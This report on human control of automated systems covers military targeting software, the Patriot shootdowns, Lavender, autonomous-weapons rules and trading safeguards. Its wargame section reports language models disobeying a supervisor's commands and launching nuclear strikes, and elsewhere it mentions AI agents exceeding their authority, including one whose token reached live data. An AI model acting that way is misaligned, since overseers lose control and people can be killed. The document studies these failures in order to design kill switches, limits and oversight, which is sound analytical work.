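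Suspending Robodebt would have been the most effective remedy, and it would have done little harm because nobody depended on receiving a debt notice. Suspending a system that people need is much harder. About 113,150 older Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the national auditor, ANAO. If a court or minister switched off the assessment tool without a replacement, that queue would grow and some people would go without care. A government that wants to be able to suspend an agent therefore needs enough trained staff to handle urgent cases by hand, using a procedure they have practised.

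## Human control of military systems

An army can't undo an air strike, so people have to exercise most of their control before the attack. Two kinds of military automation affect this control: weapons that can select and attack targets, and software that does staff work, such as analysing intelligence, drawing up lists of targets and planning operations. Most of the public argument is about the weapons, but staff work is knowledge work, and AI agents could take over much more of it.

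### Weapons that attack and software that advises

The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out its three categories:

| Category | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous** | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | The Altius drone, as its maker's chief executive described its use in 2023 |
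| **Operator-supervised** | Watches the weapon select and attack targets, and can stop it | A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode |
| **Autonomous** | Activates the weapon, then has no further part | Russia's V2U drone, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

The first category roughly matches having a human in the loop, and the second roughly matches having a human on the loop. A weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how an army chooses to use it. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision to attack.

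The categories fit staff software badly. Suppose an officer must approve every strike, and software scores 5,000 people from their phone records and sends her the 50 with the highest scores. She has formal authority because she gives each order, but the software determines which people she considers and what evidence she sees. If she has a minute for each name, she can't find out whether a phone now belongs to someone else. Much of the effective authority has moved to the software and to whoever set its threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to double the list puts 50 more people at risk of death, though the change may look like a technical setting.

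### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

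On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers readied as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers allowed them to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed a Patriot unit and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. Designers had built the system for heavy missile attacks, in which a quick automatic response makes more sense. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

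These incidents are well documented because the victims belonged to the armed forces that investigated them. They show that fatal misidentifications can happen even when a person is present. Slower human judgement might not have been safer overall, though, because a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die.

### Lavender

The evidence about Israel's Lavender system is much weaker. It comes from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Israeli army had used Lavender, an AI system, to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the report described the main check as confirming that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five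 working weeks.

According to the officers, staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At the same error rate, the whole list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake, and the sample couldn't show which ones. A firm might accept such errors in invoices because it can recover a mistaken payment.

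The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that the army had software that brought together information about suspected militants, and that people approved the strikes. In a 2023 lecture, the head of AI at the army's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find members of armed groups, but said that people made the decisions. This makes the broadest part of the denial hard to accept, but it doesn't confirm how officers used Lavender's output in Gaza. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10% error rate come from anonymous testimony. That testimony is serious evidence because the officers had direct knowledge and some described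 their own conduct, but outsiders would need the software's records to check it.

People also decided how much civilian harm to accept, and better software could not have lowered that limit. The New York Times reported in December 2024, partly from military records, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike.

### Who takes a machine's advice

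Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested when people defer to AI in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either a human analyst or an AI system, and described it as either thoroughly tested or not.

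People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on AI too much. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described. A short course on AI might therefore lead some officers to trust it more than they should.

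The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Officers have training, colleagues and legal duties that could make them more careful, but they also face fatigue and pressure to act. The experiment is better evidence about who tends to defer to AI than about how often a command staff would accept a bad target.

### Language models in simulated crises

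Other researchers have removed the human supervisors and let language models play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two such studies. In one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five showed some escalation, which was sometimes sudden. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose extreme violence.

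Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. Some models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning didn't solve the problem. Disobedience bears more directly on control than aggression does, because a commander can more safely use an aggressive model that obeys orders than one that doesn't.

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

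These results are a good reason not to give language models authority over nuclear weapons, but they don't show what a command staff would do with a model's advice. A staff would ask the model for a summary or several options, argue about them and consult people who know the adversary. In the games, the model's choice took effect without these steps. The researchers also wrote the list of possible actions and the rules for their consequences, and a model may treat the exercise as a strategy game or fiction. The three models in Payne's games are well behind the best models of late 2026, which could behave better or worse.

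In a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, 214 national security experts and several language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices but differed significantly on particular actions. This comparison helps a little, but to learn how AI advice affects a military staff, researchers would have to give some teams of officers advice with planted errors, give other teams none, and compare their orders.

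### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither the Pentagon nor international bodies have settled what that phrase means. US diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

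The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict these reviews are. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

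The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only recommends whom to attack could therefore fall outside its reviews, even if officers accept nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the "software kill chain", which runs from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would close much of the gap, though officials would have to decide which intelligence software counts as part of the weapon.

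In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days to do so and requires it to review the directive every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how a system works and what it does, and correct it when necessary. This is a reasonable definition of oversight, but it doesn't specify how often people must check the system, or whether they must do so before an attack.

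The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command to get autonomous systems into use faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, which requires authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to choose a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The mission does not specify much about how much freedom those systems will have, and the directive would still apply to them, but an organisation judged by how fast it delivers weapons has a reason to see reviews as an obstacle.

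International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

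The drafters will also have to agree on what human control means. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, forty-two states have called for "meaningful human control", while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A state that accepts NATO's wording could let a weapon select its own targets and still argue that its officers used enough judgement when they launched it.

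### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, refused to remove its contract's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

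Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that mass surveillance threatened democratic freedoms. It supported other military uses and did not rule out fully autonomous weapons in the future. The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military uses its tools. It said it had no interest in illegal surveillance, but would not give a supplier a say over individual operations or risk the supplier withdrawing a tool that troops depended on.

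After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon got six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that withdrawal was already difficult.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But on 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

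The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into wider policy. Companies must not be able to block or disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how the military uses AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*).

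The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted people to control military AI, but they disagreed about which people. The Pentagon has a strong argument that voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company, and that a tool its supplier can switch off is dangerous in war. Its assurance that it will use AI lawfully is less reassuring, because US law doesn't generally prohibit autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive on them. Anthropic's concern about reliability is also well founded, because AI agents have exceeded their authority in tests. But Anthropic's limits apply only to its own models, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts any lawful use. If the public wants such limits to last, Congress will have to write them into law.

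### Whether speed and rivalry force people out

If 200 drones attack a ship within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only six. Insisting on individual approval would mean losing the ship, so the navy will let the defences fire automatically. Jamming creates similar pressure, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator must either continue without human control or abandon its mission. If one side accepts the risk of letting weapons act without approval and gains an advantage, the other has a reason to do the same.

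This argument is strong for defence against missiles and drones, but much weaker for staff work. An army that plans to bomb someone at home can usually spend more than 20 seconds checking who he is. If officers don't have the time, it is often because their superiors want more targets, and they could choose otherwise. Rivalry can still influence that choice, since a commander may fear that the enemy is planning faster.

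Commanders also have their own reasons to keep control. A weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft or ignores an order to stop helps the enemy, and an officer who loses control of it may lose her career. This may be why operators reportedly keep the final decision over a drone that could attack without them. But commanders don't suffer all the harm their mistakes cause, so they have a strong interest in software that recognises their own troops and a weaker one in software that recognises civilians. A weapon that always obeys is also dangerous, because it would carry out an unlawful order that a human soldier could refuse.

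Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for keeping people in control. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five US missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions, so intense rivalry doesn't always lead countries to give up human control.

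The precedent is less helpful for ordinary weapons. Leaders almost never have to consider a nuclear launch, so they lose little by insisting on human approval, while an army at war may make hundreds of decisions to attack every day. Nuclear agreements are also easier to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads of two Soviet missiles to tell them apart, since they looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement can show whether a drone will wait for its operator's approval, and a software update could change the drone's behavior after the inspectors leave.

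Even with nuclear weapons, human control of the launch order doesn't cover the staff work before it. The Pentagon's command-and-control strategy uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that one of its aims is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president might be the only person who can order a launch and still depend on software to judge whether an attack has begun. Petrov could overrule his computer because he had an independent reason to doubt it.

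## Electronic trading as an earlier case of automated decisions

Stock exchanges have long had to deal with decisions made too fast for human approval. Software now places most orders to buy and sell shares, and it can send thousands in the time a person needs to read one. If people still control these markets, they must do it without approving each order. Accidents in 2010 and 2012 show which other controls worked and which were missing.

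### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, investigated the fall together. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report.

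At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It used an algorithm that targeted 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

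The 9% rule made sense only if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. But many of the first contracts the fund sold probably went to high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, and these firms soon began trading contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. If such trading raises the market's volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the rule raises the fund's sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts.

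At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, though nobody could have worked out the cause of the fall in five seconds. The algorithm then sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes while prices were rising, so the speed of its selling alone can't explain the crash, which also depended on the shortage of buyers.

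The shortage of buyers then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some firms withdrew completely, while others traded by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but it left the market with few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny because the only offers to buy that remained were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

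Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that were 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. level. People made the most important decisions before the crash, when they chose the algorithm and set the thresholds for pauses. Only software was fast enough to intervene during the steepest fall, and people repaired some of the damage afterwards.

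### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital had much more time to react but still lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes what went wrong.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades without testing whether the old function still worked. When customers' orders activated the function in 2012, it kept sending orders to the market because it no longer had the count that would have stopped it. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

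Knight's staff had warnings. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

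Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders, and the firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions had built up at a steady rate, an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the orders within a second.

Instead, the staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Forty-five minutes was enough time to disconnect the system, but not to understand the fault. Knight had people on the loop but no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

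In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### How the controls work

In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block faulty orders before they reach the market. Software compares each order with limits on price and size, and checks for duplicates. It can reject an order for a million shares from someone who normally buys a hundred, without evaluating whether the shares are a good investment.

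A run of small orders can pass these checks and still ruin a firm, so the rule also requires limits on the total credit or capital at risk, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. These limits must count pending orders as well as completed trades, which Knight's limits for its trading groups did not do. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

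A cut-off switch disconnects a program or a whole firm from the market. Software can trigger it when losses pass a threshold, as it did for some strategies at one Knight trading group. A person can also trigger it, but may hesitate if disconnecting a healthy system would be expensive. A rule to disconnect first and investigate later reduces that hesitation. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts after the Hugging Face attack.

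These controls might not have prevented the flash crash, because the mutual fund did want to sell and each of its orders could have been acceptable by itself. Exchanges therefore also limit how far prices can move. Since the crash, US rules have prevented trades outside a price band around each share's recent price and banned the absurd placeholder offers, as SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* explains.

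Finally, exchanges can cancel trades that were clearly mistaken, but this helps only some victims. In 2010, a shareholder whose automatic order sold at half the earlier price got nothing back, because exchanges cancelled only sales at least 60% below that price. Knight's losses also show that a firm can't count on cancellation to undo its own mistakes.

### The trading halts of March 2020

Exchanges can stop all trading when the whole market falls. US exchanges introduced these market-wide halts after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The flash crash didn't trigger one, because the index fell about 9% and the first level of halt required a 10% fall before 2:30 p.m. Under the rules adopted in 2012, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The two 15-minute halts apply only before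 3:25 p.m.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives these figures:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the day's close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
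| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

Software checked the index every second and sent the message that led exchanges to halt trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Staff at the exchanges and regulators joined a conference call before each halt and stayed on it until trading resumed. CME halted its futures by hand after hearing of each halt on the call, about a minute late, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

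The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices did become less volatile after trading resumed, but they might have done so without a halt. The group represented the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advice from large trading and investment firms, so its members were judging a system they ran. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

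Halts may also cause some of the selling they interrupt. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and a fund needs cash within minutes. The fund sells now in case a halt locks it in, and its sales push the index closer to the 7% drop that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become more volatile and trading surges as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported the model.

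The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and kept falling after each of the four halts but never reached 13%. This is a weak test because it is based on how far the index fell, not on whether selling sped up near a threshold.

Evidence from China is mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down as individual shares approached their daily price limits. The two controls may interact. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), which studied a small group of stocks, found that one measure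 of the pull towards a share's price ceiling grew sixfold as a market-wide halt approached.

The design of a halt therefore matters. In October 1997, US stock prices hit the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt, which closed the market for the day. The thresholds were close together, and the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell. AI agents that knew a threshold could rush to act before it was reached, and do so faster than people.

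### What regulators say about AI agents

Older trading algorithms mostly follow rules that people chose. AI agents could interpret news and choose their own strategies, and regulators worry that many agents will make the same choice at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, devoted its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) to AI. In March 2026 it asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

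A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations, including tests of herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might need new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). She also said that having a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

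The Bank has looked at cut-off switches as an alternative, an idea Computer Weekly covered in July in *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). By 30 September, the governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November, the committee again warned that autonomous AI could amplify volatility and shortages of ready cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

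Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns on 16 November. He warned that traders might rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, and that customers' agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)).

These are warnings about possible losses, not reports of losses that AI agents have caused. The flash crash makes the concern about herding credible, because much simpler programs did damage by reacting to one another. It also shows a danger of kill switches. A regulator that cut off a widely used AI model while prices were falling would remove buyers as well as sellers, as the trading firms' own pauses did in 2010. A bank run would be even harder to handle, because the withdrawals are genuine and cancelling them would leave customers unable to pay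 their bills.

### Whether the controls would work elsewhere

Controls on trading are feasible because orders come in only a few kinds, pass through central venues and leave a record. Exchanges can also often undo a trade, since one share in a company is as good as another. Agents that do other work meet some of these conditions:

| Condition | Writing code | Negotiating | Sending messages |
|---|---|---|---|
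| **Few kinds of action** | No, though there are few ways to release code | No | Few kinds of action, but unlimited content |
| **A central venue** | Often, if all code goes through one release system | Rarely | Often, if all messages go through the firm's own server |
| **A record** | Usually | Only if the talks are in writing or recorded | Usually |
| **Reversible** | Usually before release, less often afterwards | Mostly before anyone signs | Rarely once someone has read the message |

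Coding is the knowledge work most like trading. A firm can require every change to pass through one system that runs tests, releases the change to a few users first, and restores the previous version if errors rise. This protects the firm only if the agent has no other route to the live system. The agent at PocketOS had another route because its access token also worked on the company's live data.

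Trading limits work partly because software can continuously add up how much money is at risk. A firm can also give a negotiating agent a maximum price, which software can check as easily as a broker's limit. But the agent can harm the firm without exceeding that price, for example by revealing that the firm will run out of stock on Friday. The firm can't undo the disclosure, and no market price will show within seconds how much money the firm lost because of it.

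A server can limit how many messages an agent sends and to whom, but it can't use a simple rule to distinguish a polite reply from a promise the firm can't keep. An AI checker might be able to distinguish them, but it could miss the same problems as the agent. The firm could delay each message by ten minutes so that someone can stop it, though that helps only if someone reads it in that time.

Pauses also cause unusually little disruption in share trading, which stops every night and at weekends. Many offices could pause an agent for 15 minutes without much trouble, but an agency that assesses people for urgent care can't stop for long unless trained staff can take over.

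Controls like these suit the agent that pays a firm's suppliers, because its payments are easy to count and go through a bank. If it normally pays out 40,000 euros a day, a daily cap of 60,000 enforced by the bank would limit the damage from a fault like Knight's, even if nobody at the firm was watching. But the cap wouldn't stop the agent from delaying payments to the wrong suppliers every day, since a delay lowers the day's total.
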